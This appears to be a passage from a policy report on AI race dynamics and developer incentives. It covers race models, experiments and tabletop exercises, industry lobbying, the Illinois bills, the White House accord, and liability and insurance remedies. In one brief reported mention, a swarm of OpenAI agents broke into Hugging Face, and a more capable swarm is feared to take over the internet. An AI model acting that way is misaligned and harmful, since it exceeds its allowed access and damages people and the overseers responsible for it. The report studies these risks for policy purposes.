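If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, teams take the risk and are better off. Above 78%, they are careful. In between, they take a risk that leaves them all worse off. Regulation would help only in this middle range. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a careful team is more likely to meet at least one reckless rival.

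Teams can take too little risk, rather than too much, when the finish is so far off that they live on what they earn along the way. In an example from Han and colleagues, two careful teams earn 1 each per step, while two unsafe teams earn 2 each because they save the cost of precautions. Unsafe teams therefore earn more on average as long as the chance of disaster is below 50%. But if nobody monitors safety, teams that start carefully and then copy their rival's last move come to dominate once the chance exceeds 25%. Between 25% and 50%, the teams would earn more if they took more risk, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage them to do so.

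That conclusion counts only the teams' own earnings. In the short race with a 10% risk, two unsafe teams earn 35% more than two careful ones. That advantage would vanish if each disaster also cost outsiders about 1.2 times the prize, and a catastrophe would cost them far more. Han and colleagues examined disasters that also hurt the rival team. This left the thresholds unchanged in a short race and made teams less careful in a long one, because care no longer protected them. Tan's shared loss cancels out for much the same reason.

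### Volunteers in a race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, the lead author of the theory, recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

The volunteers played in pairs, each acting as a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose "Safe", which moved them one step forward, or "Unsafe", which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

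The winner, but not the losers, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

| Maximum risk | Average points each if both always play safe | Average points each if both always play unsafe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
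| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

By the same reasoning, the two thresholds for these payoffs are 13% and 66%, so players should take risks in the 10% and 60% treatments and be careful at 90%. Unsafe choices instead fell by eight percentage points between 10% and 60% and did not fall between 60% and 90%. The researchers had preregistered the comparison between 60% and 90%, expecting a drop, and added the 10% treatment later. Players' general taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe play.

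They then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was that players responded to their rivals. A player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had more than twice the odds of choosing it next, equivalent to a rise in probability from 50% to about 70%.

The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, being one step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, for example from a 50% chance to 57%. After a player's own unsafe move, this pattern disappeared, and if anything the leader was more likely to be unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han had also planned an analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, and in it the effects of trailing and of the rival's last move both fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

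The trailing effect is still plausible because it resembles gambling for resurrection. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was losing anyway risked little by being unsafe.

The experiment had no group of people developing technology alone, so it cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. Some players may have wanted to move faster even without a rival. As in the experiments on bonuses, the sums were also tiny, at most £5 for the whole session.

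The players also risked only their own winnings. The experiment therefore tests whether people take risks to win, but it provides little evidence about whether they take more risks when strangers bear the loss.

### Acting out the race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a table-top exercise about developing advanced AI. Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, they take political actions and divide up their research effort, and can keep some choices secret. If a team builds AI powerful enough to transform society, a dice roll usually helps decide whether it is safe. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

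In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy such an AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns. No team did, although many players worked in AI or were training to. Companies often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it themselves. In quite a few games, the side falling behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and usually at least one team secretly broke the agreement. Still, the games that went well tended to involve cooperation between governments or a pause before the most advanced systems.

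Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that a race between the companies almost always developed when all research was public. Players could still get ahead by taking the next step first, which may be why this seems to contradict Gan's result. Real publication probably resembles the exercise more closely, since companies can use their findings before they share them.

This evidence is weaker than the experiment's. Three facilitators drew the lessons from memory and from notes that covered only 17 of the 43 games. They also helped design the exercise, decided the results of many moves and wrote the paper. The rules make companies race ahead unless governments act early, so they partly determine how often races occur. No one ran a version without rivals for comparison.

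The teams' refusal to wait is the most striking result, but the format may partly explain it. Teams usually reached the most powerful AI on the last turn, so a team that held back had no later turn to deploy a safer version.

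## Incentives or sincere optimism

A developer may take a risk that society should refuse because of its payoff, its rivals, or an honest belief that the risk is small or worth taking. In the base model's example, society's cutoff for acceptable risk was 9%. Suppose the true risk of a new AI model is 20%.

A developer with a loss share of 0.001 has a cutoff of 83%, so it launches even if it knows the true risk. A developer whose gain and loss shares match has the same 9% cutoff as society. If it knows the true risk, it would hold back if it had no rivals, but it may launch if it is sure a rival will release something equally dangerous. Even without rivals, it will launch if it sincerely believes the risk is 5%.

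All three explanations may be true of one company, but they predict different behaviour:

| Explanation | Private conduct | Lobbying | Response to new evidence of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed payoff | Skimps on precautions that mainly protect outsiders | Seeks limits on its own liability | Changes little unless the danger threatens the company |
| Race | Won't hold back alone if a rival would get ahead | Wants limits that bind everyone | Wants joint limits more, but keeps pace until it gets them |
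| Sincere optimism | Holds back models it thinks dangerous, even at a cost | Sees strict limits as unnecessary and cares little about liability | Slows down once convinced |

An optimistic developer should care little about liability because it does not expect to pay. If a developer has $500 billion to lose and puts the chance of a ruinous lawsuit at 0.01%, complete protection from such lawsuits is worth $50 million to it. If it puts the chance at 10%, protection is worth $50 billion.

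### Who ends up building

Even if every developer is honest and their estimates are right on average, the ones that go ahead will tend to be those that underestimate the risk. Suppose a project has a true risk of 20%, and five developers estimate it at 5%, 12%, 20%, 28% and 35%, which average to 20%. If each builds only when its estimate is below 9%, four hold back, but the first builds and exposes everyone to the danger.

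The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg use the term "unilateralist's curse" for a problem that arises when any member of a group can act alone and the result affects everybody. If each of five developers independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging a harmful project safe, the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. With ten developers it is 89%.

This assumes the developers make their mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same faulty safety test, they would be wrong together, and the chance would stay at 20%. Real developers read much of the same research and hire from one another, so the true figure is probably in between.

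The curse applies only to harmful projects. When a project is good, it helps that one confident developer can go ahead while the others hesitate. If five developers each had a 20% chance of misjudging any project, giving each of them a veto would block a good one 67% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong only 6% of the time, whether the project was good or harmful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that someone who alone favours going ahead should treat the others' restraint as evidence that she is mistaken.

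Career choices have a similar effect. People who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build rarely start AI companies, and some employees who come to that view leave. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* mentions two researchers who resigned from Anthropic shortly before mid-September 2026. One, Jon Benton, said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". The other, Jacob Coxon, had earlier worked at OpenAI and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). But Coxon also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", so some worried people stay.

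### How large the leaders think the risk is

Some AI leaders have given high estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Dario Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a figure that The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* repeats. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, told the podcaster Joe Rogan in February 2025 that the chance of annihilation was 20%. Growiec and Prettner reported a range of 10% to 25% that year for Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman. Other executives have played down fears of runaway AI, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, according to CityNews' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

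These numbers are hard to compare with other estimates, because "really, really badly" could mean many things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a stricter definition, under which a catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. In late 2025, its 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, and could revise their answers after seeing other people's anonymous ratings and reasons. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as they were. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and at 16.6% for competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems. Even with pragmatic precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

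Taking these percentages literally would be a mistake. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But the risks overlap, and the researchers describe their numbers as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The study's threshold for a catastrophe is also lower than this report's, since Anthropic had enough cash in September 2026 to pay for $100 billion of damage. Forecasters in an earlier tournament cited by the study put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at about 3%.

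So the leaders who have given figures do not seem to think AI is much safer than outside experts do. If they are optimists, they must be optimistic about something else, possibly the benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In Charles Jones's calculations, selfish people with ordinary attitudes to risk might accept a 29% chance of extinction in return for rapid growth and a halved death rate. Someone who expected such benefits could sincerely think a 25% risk worth taking.

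The leaders may also be optimistic about their own companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong.

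Developers cannot all be right that the danger comes mainly from the others. Suppose five equally dangerous developers agree that the total risk is 25%, but each thinks it contributes only one percentage point. Their estimates of their own contributions add up to five points, leaving 20 that no developer attributes to itself.

### When the payoff shapes the belief

A payoff can also change what people believe, without anyone lying. Experts disagree widely about AI, so a manager who wants to launch can find a respectable argument that the risk is low, and may check alarming arguments more carefully than reassuring ones. The Space Shuttle's managers, who had a launch schedule to keep, estimated the risk of losing a Shuttle to be a thousand times lower than the working engineers did. Amodei has also warned about the influence of money. According to Quartz, his January 2026 essay called the trillions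 of dollars at stake in AI a "trap".

Financial incentives can also raise stated estimates of risk. A company that calls its product dangerous is telling customers that it is powerful, and The Business Times notes that some people have dismissed the executives' warnings as marketing. A leader could therefore overstate the danger of AI in general while understating the danger of the company's next model.

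One way to detect motivated belief is to see whether people's estimates change when their financial stake does. Researchers could ask employees for confidential estimates before and after they sell their shares, but nobody seems to have done this. The resignations are weak evidence, because Coxon and Benton may have spoken more freely once they had less to lose, or they may always have been more worried than the colleagues who stayed. Whether the optimism is motivated or sincere matters for the remedies in the next section, because a rule that made developers bear more of the loss might correct a motivated belief but would do much less to correct a sincere one.

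### A liability shield in Illinois

In February 2026 an Illinois state senator introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which would protect developers from liability for some of the worst harm their models could do. It covers "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm has to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime for a human. A developer would not be liable if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety protocol, and had published a report on the model at its release. The protocol has to cover subjects such as testing and cybersecurity, but the bill sets no standard for how strict it must be.

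In the base model, this would give a merely careless developer a loss share of zero for any harm above the threshold. If its carelessness caused $999 million of damage, the developer could owe the full amount, but if the damage reached $1 billion, it would owe nothing. Limited liability only removes a developer's reason to stop a ruinous accident from getting worse, whereas near the threshold the bill would have made the worse accident cheaper for the developer.

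OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, which Wired first reported in April (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology, and it hoped state laws would inform a national framework. Anthropic said a good transparency law should not give companies a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set a very low bar, because the law typically ignores companies' state of mind when they do highly dangerous things.

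OpenAI's support fits the skewed payoff best, since a company that thought such harm almost impossible would gain little from the shield. A more innocent explanation is that a careful company might fear that a jury would blame it for a criminal's act, and that this fear could keep useful models off the market. But a negligence rule already protects a careful developer if courts judge its precautions accurately, and SB 3444 would also have protected careless ones. Anthropic's opposition is only weak evidence against the skewed payoff in its own case, because it had little to lose by opposing the bill. The experts Munis consulted thought the bill was unlikely to pass, and Anthropic's reputation rests on safety.

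The bill did not reach a vote. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Legislators instead passed SB 315, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). SB 315 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to hire an independent auditor every year.

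Anthropic and OpenAI both backed SB 315. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that several technology trade groups opposed it because certified auditors and agreed safety standards did not yet exist. The governor signed the bill on 6 July, and the required audits begin in 2028. They will check whether a developer follows its own published framework, but not whether that framework is good enough, so the law constrains a company with a vague framework very little.

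### Asking for limits on everyone

A sceptic can test the race explanation. If developers want to slow down but would fall behind by doing so alone, we should expect them to lobby for limits on everyone and go as fast as they can until they get them. When others called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the real dangers. A sceptic could reasonably have concluded that the companies were content with their speed.

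That became harder to argue in 2026. In June, Anthropic proposed that the top developers find a coordinated way to pause, although OpenAI argued for a different approach (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In late July, more than 1,200 workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta asked Washington to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, 2026). Altman had discussed the "need" to slow down, and the people building AI increasingly agreed that no company could risk slowing down alone (Axios, 2026).

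Amodei published his plan on 12 September. It has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise forbid it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

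Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

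His rivals quickly agreed, at least in general terms. Altman said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk then said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work. In July he had proposed an industry standards body that would test models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump said no and that China's leader Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

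The companies did ask for limits on everyone, as the race explanation predicts. Anthropic acted alone only on the step that required little sacrifice, and made the slowdown itself depend on others. Amodei's change of mind also fits sincere belief, since he named the evidence that caused it. But a company in the lead has another reason to want a joint slowdown, which would preserve its lead. The sceptic's test therefore can't distinguish a company that feels trapped from one that is protecting its position. A better test would be whether a company supported a limit that hurt it more than its rivals.

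Anthropic's draft federal bill does not settle this. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, citing Politico, says that the government could block a model only if it risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a developer losing control of its AI. An independent evaluator, whom the developer could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a danger to the Commerce Department. The department would take the evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other federal agency could order a halt. Anthropic described the proposals as "sensible policies" that it had advocated since June.

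According to Tom's Hardware, the draft would let the government stop a particular release but would not limit the pace of development. In his second essay, in November, Amodei went further and called for laws with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such limits would probably constrain Anthropic and OpenAI more than developers whose AI does less of their research, so his support for them is better evidence of sincerity. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks AI can be built safely.

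### The White House accord

The companies signed a much weaker agreement with the government than they had asked for. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads or presidents of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee the process.

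Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. According to *Incumbent Advantage*, from the newsletter AI Central, all the signatories already had internal controls, and the accord required less than any of them had publicly demanded.

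Nothing in this document stopped the companies from promising more, though it may be an unfair measure of their wishes. Trump had promised earlier that day not to limit AI development, so they may have signed the only agreement available. But two weeks earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Huang and Zuckerberg, who were less worried about runaway AI, also signed, which suggests that the accord required very little of a company, whatever it believed.

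Anthropic's and OpenAI's promise to admit outside evaluators was more demanding, but thezvi reports that the companies have let evaluators in without giving them the full access they promised. The companies also want to protect their intellectual property, as the race explanation would predict, because a developer's secrets are worth most to its rivals.

### Holding back a model

Developers also held back some models without a law or joint agreement requiring it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only a restricted group access to Claude Mythos, saying that the model posed unique cybersecurity threats. Daniel Didech, a sponsor of SB 315, cited this decision as proof that the dangers were real, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

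Anthropic's restricted release looks like sincere concern, and a race alone is unlikely to explain it, since a rival could have used the delay to win customers. But restricting a release requires little sacrifice. Anthropic gave up public sales for a while, but it kept the model and could use it in its own research. Musk later drew this distinction between withholding capabilities and slowing research.

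The restraint also concerned the kind of harm that developers have the strongest incentives to prevent. If criminals had used Mythos to break into hospitals or banks, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits, angry customers and government investigations, and could have paid for much of the damage. Even a developer that cared only about money might have held the model back. Government pressure may have contributed too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that fears about cyberattacks pushed the Trump administration into improvising regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

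OpenAI's restraint is open to the same doubts. It halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the White House meeting, and ABC News reports that it also delayed its stock market listing while it continued its safety work. Either decision could have been costly. But according to AI Central, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer law, had already been investigating the company for weeks, so OpenAI had reason to protect itself as well as the public.

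### The charge of self-serving lobbying

Critics say the leading developers want regulation because it would protect them from competition. AI Central argues that if Congress turned the accord into law, the signatories would already meet the rules they had written, while smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights would have to pay for new safety teams and audits. It reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has described the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

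Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can make AI more dangerous, but argues that Amodei should not set the pace. His company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public on the promise of a $30 trillion market. When Anthropic first proposed a coordinated pause in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

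Amodei replies that Anthropic has advocated regulation for years, even when accused of hype or of trying to capture its regulators, and that it has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. In the passages of the November essay that thezvi quotes, he says that federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from liability. An incumbent that wanted one weak national rule would be unlikely to ask for either. OpenAI presents its support for state laws as a step toward a national framework. It says companies need clear expectations about safety, transparency and accountability as AI systems become more sophisticated.

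SB 315 offers some evidence for both sides. It applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does little to keep small companies out. The two best-known developers also broke with much of their industry's lobby to support it. On the other hand, Anthropic said the law was based on practices that the leading developers already followed voluntarily. Amodei's position on liability would not cost Anthropic much either. He wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, which is roughly the existing negligence standard, not strict liability.

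A rule can protect a market leader and make AI safer at the same time, so the motive behind a rule is weak evidence of whether the rule is good. Motives matter more when a company makes a promise that nobody can enforce, because the company may drop the promise once keeping it becomes expensive. Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely is an example. The company's own leaders would have to reach that conclusion, and they would lose a great deal of money if they did.

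## Making developers bear the risk

Since nobody can enforce a developer's promise to stop, lawyers and economists have proposed rules that would make caution profitable or let someone else decide whether to proceed. Each proposal addresses a different cause of excessive risk, so considering them is also a way to test whether moral hazard is the right diagnosis. Higher damages, for example, should restrain a developer that expects others to bear the loss, but would have much less effect on one that sincerely believes the risk is low or is sure a rival will go ahead anyway.

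### Punitive damages for near misses

A court cannot collect damages after an extinction, and it can collect only part of them after a disaster that bankrupts the developer. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, who teaches law at Touro, proposes that courts collect the missing money earlier. When a model causes a smaller accident that could have gone much worse, the developer would pay punitive damages, an amount beyond the harm the victim suffered, to reflect the catastrophe that the developer risked.

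In Weil's example, releasing a system carries a 0.01% risk of a million deaths and a 0.0001% risk of human extinction. These risks amount to 100 and 8,000 expected deaths, or $1 billion and $80 billion at $10 million a life. Suppose the release also had a 10% chance of a survivable accident, in which the model breaks into a bank and does $100 million of damage. To charge the developer for the first risk alone, a court would have to add $10 billion to the $100 million, because the accident would happen only one time in ten.

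Under ordinary liability, a safeguard that halved all of these risks would save the developer $5 million on average. With the extra $10 billion at stake, it would save $505 million on average, so it would be worth buying even if it cost $200 million.

The developer might instead train its model to leave banks alone. If that halved the chance of the accident and courts still added $10 billion, the developer would save the same $505 million without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil therefore wants courts to consider how much precautions against the accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, and to add more when they would have reduced it a lot.

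Including the extinction risk raises the extra damages to $810 billion, which is more than a developer worth $500 billion can pay. The developer's wealth therefore limits its liability again, which is the problem Weil was trying to get around. His rule would still raise the developer's expected loss from $10 million to $50 billion.

Weil thinks the main advantage of liability is that the government doesn't need to know which precautions work. He wants developers to be "as cautious as I would be if I owned the world" and to work out for themselves what that means. Juries would have to estimate tiny probabilities that experts dispute, but he thinks rough guesses are good enough as long as they are not consistently too high or too low.

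American law is a larger obstacle. Courts currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary damages. In the example, punitive damages are 100 times as large as ordinary damages. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that suitable smaller accidents may be hard to find, that courts would estimate the risks inconsistently, and that developers might benefit more from spending on lawyers than on safety work. If a model's first serious failure were the catastrophe, no court would have had a chance to make the developer pay for the risk beforehand.

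### Research against the worst cases

Extra damages for smaller accidents also reward some kinds of safety research more than others. Chen and Hua's *Product Safety in the Age of AI* analyses products such as self-driving cars, which can cause ordinary accidents but may also carry an extreme risk too large for full liability. It finds that making firms pay more than the harm caused by ordinary accidents can discourage them from giving the AI too much autonomy. This can benefit society even if the firms then do less research.

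A well-designed liability rule can bring about the right amount of both autonomy and research when the research reduces the AI's general risk, but no liability rule achieves full efficiency when the research is aimed at the extreme risk. In the 2026 *Economic Journal* version, Chen and Hua add that regulations limiting the extreme risk can do better.

Higher damages may encourage some safety research without encouraging research that prevents catastrophes. A carmaker might have to choose between two projects. One would improve its software overall and save $100 million a year in damages for crashes. The other would only stop a hacker from taking over every car at once, a disaster that would bankrupt the company many times over. If courts doubled the damages for crashes, the first project would save $200 million a year, but the second would be worth no more to the company than before, because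 the disaster would bankrupt it either way. Likewise, an AI developer facing higher damages might spend more on stopping its chatbot from giving bad medical advice but nothing extra on finding out whether a model deceives its testers.

### Making rivals pay the rest

Another way to get past the limit on what one company can pay for a catastrophe is to make other developers cover the excess. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes this, modeled on the American state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. Riskier developers would owe more, under a formula based on measures such as computing power and revenue from AI.

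Suppose there are five equally risky developers, each worth $500 billion. If one caused $1 trillion of harm, it would lose everything and the other four would pay $125 billion each. If the harm were $5 trillion, all five would lose everything, and the victims would recover half their losses instead of the tenth that the responsible developer could pay alone.

The developer that caused the harm loses $500 billion with or without this rule, so the rule gives it no new reason to be careful. Friedman hopes the rule would lead its rivals to watch it. Developers might agree on audits and share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour, and he suggests exempting such agreements from antitrust law. They might also set up a joint insurance fund, as many large American law firms have done, and charge careless members more.

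Sharing losses can create moral hazard if a developer expects its rivals to pay. Friedman would therefore normally make rivals pay only once the responsible developer has run out of money, so that its whole worth serves as a deductible. He can imagine exceptions, such as when bankruptcy would hand the developer's technology to a less scrupulous owner. He also points out that the moral hazard already exists, because the public now bears any losses a developer can't cover. Rivals are better placed than the public to reduce it.

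In a race, however, the rule would give a developer less reason to hold back alone. Under ordinary liability, a developer does not pay for a rival's accident, so if its own accident would cost it $500 billion, holding back saves it the whole amount. Under Friedman's rule, holding back would save it only $375 billion if the harm were $1 trillion, because it would still owe $125 billion for the rival's accident. If the harm were $5 trillion, it would save nothing. The developer would owe the shared part of the bill whoever caused the accident, so that part cancels out of its decision, much as the catastrophe itself does in Tan's race model. The rule would, however, give developers more reason to agree on limits.

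The rule also depends on victims winning their cases. Friedman accepts that if courts rarely hold the first developer liable, its rivals have little to fear.

### Money the developer puts up first

Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes requiring developers to put money into a locked account or a catastrophe bond before deploying artificial general intelligence. A developer could lose this money if its AI proved unsafe. A rival that held back would have no such money at stake, so the possible loss would no longer be the same for both and would not cancel out.

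In the earlier example, where a catastrophe costs each of the two players 1,000, they would race for any prize above about 16. A planner who counted both players' losses would deploy only for a prize above about 512. The money at stake raises the first figure:

| Money the leader must put up | Smallest prize worth racing for |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 500 | 172 |
| 1,000 | 328 |
| 1,590 | 512 |

If the winner takes the whole prize, the sum a developer must post to match the planner's choice is exactly twice each player's loss from a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* acknowledges that nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe, but any amount helps.

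Tan also suggests making the winner share the prize, through what other researchers call a windfall clause. With these numbers, the follower would have to receive 49% of the prize, instead of 10%, for players to wait as long as the planner would. If each player lost only 10 in a catastrophe, a share of 14% would be enough. The two remedies can partly replace each other. Giving the follower 30% of the prize would cut the required deposit from 1,590 to 770. Persuading the winner to hand over the follower's share might be hard if, as Tan assumes, the winner then dominated the world.

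A penalty collected after extinction would not deter anyone, so Tan proposes that a developer should lose its deposit for launching without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. This is harsher than the rule in the equations, where the developer loses the deposit only if the AI is unsafe. If the loss were certain, a deposit of 500 would raise the smallest prize worth racing for to about 797 instead of 172. The proposal would also make the scheme a form of prior approval, with a fine for launching without it. Tan admits that a developer might willingly pay that fine to gain total dominance.

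Tan assumes that the same flaw in an AI could cause either extinction or a smaller disaster, and so expects such a penalty to reduce the risk of both. Chen and Hua's result shows that this assumption matters, because if preventing extinction takes research that does nothing to prevent ordinary accidents, a certificate helps only when the certifier checks for extinction risk in particular.

### Making harm easier to prove

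Several proposals, including strict liability, would help victims win in court. A blog post from LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, predicts that under negligence courts will ask only whether a developer used established safety techniques, much as they ask whether a driver was drunk or speeding. They probably won't ask whether it was reasonable to build such a powerful system at all. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whether or not building the system was reasonable.

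Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts hesitate to add new activities, and that they usually stop applying the rule to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their possession. A new law could settle whether strict liability applies to AI developers.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, has written a bill for states to copy, summarised in its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). A developer would be strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or destroyed $1 billion of property. The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would have ended a careless developer's liability once damage reached $1 billion, the same threshold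 at which this bill would make liability strict.

The model legislation covers only general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the AI acted on its own, and contracts that shift their liability to business customers would be void. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by altered copies.

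In the earlier computer-worm example, the clinic had a 70% chance of clearing each of six hurdles, and so a 12% chance of winning. The model bill would remove the need to prove duty, carelessness and, for models that the developer still controls, foreseeability. The clinic's chance would rise to 34%. It would reach 49% if class actions, which the bill allows, made small claims worth bringing. The clinic would still have to find out which model the criminal used and prove that it caused the damage. (One clinic's loss would not count as a catastrophe under the bill, but the worm's total damage might.)

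The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, takes a related approach and would treat AI systems as products. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that victims could sue over a defective design, a missing warning or a broken promise about the product, or under strict liability. They could use an accident as evidence of a defect if defects ordinarily cause accidents of that kind. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that judges bring a similar "malfunction doctrine" into negligence law, which would not require Congress to act.

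Making liability easier to prove raises the chance that a developer pays, but not the maximum it can pay. If the harm is $5 trillion and the developer is worth $500 billion, raising its chance of losing in court from 12% to 49% raises its expected share of the loss from 1.2% to 4.9%.

### Insurance that checks for safety

Insurance could help prevent disasters as well as pay victims, because an insurer that would lose money in a disaster has a reason to inspect its customers, charge more for unsafe practices or refuse cover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that Congress or the states should require the largest developers to carry cover for catastrophes. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

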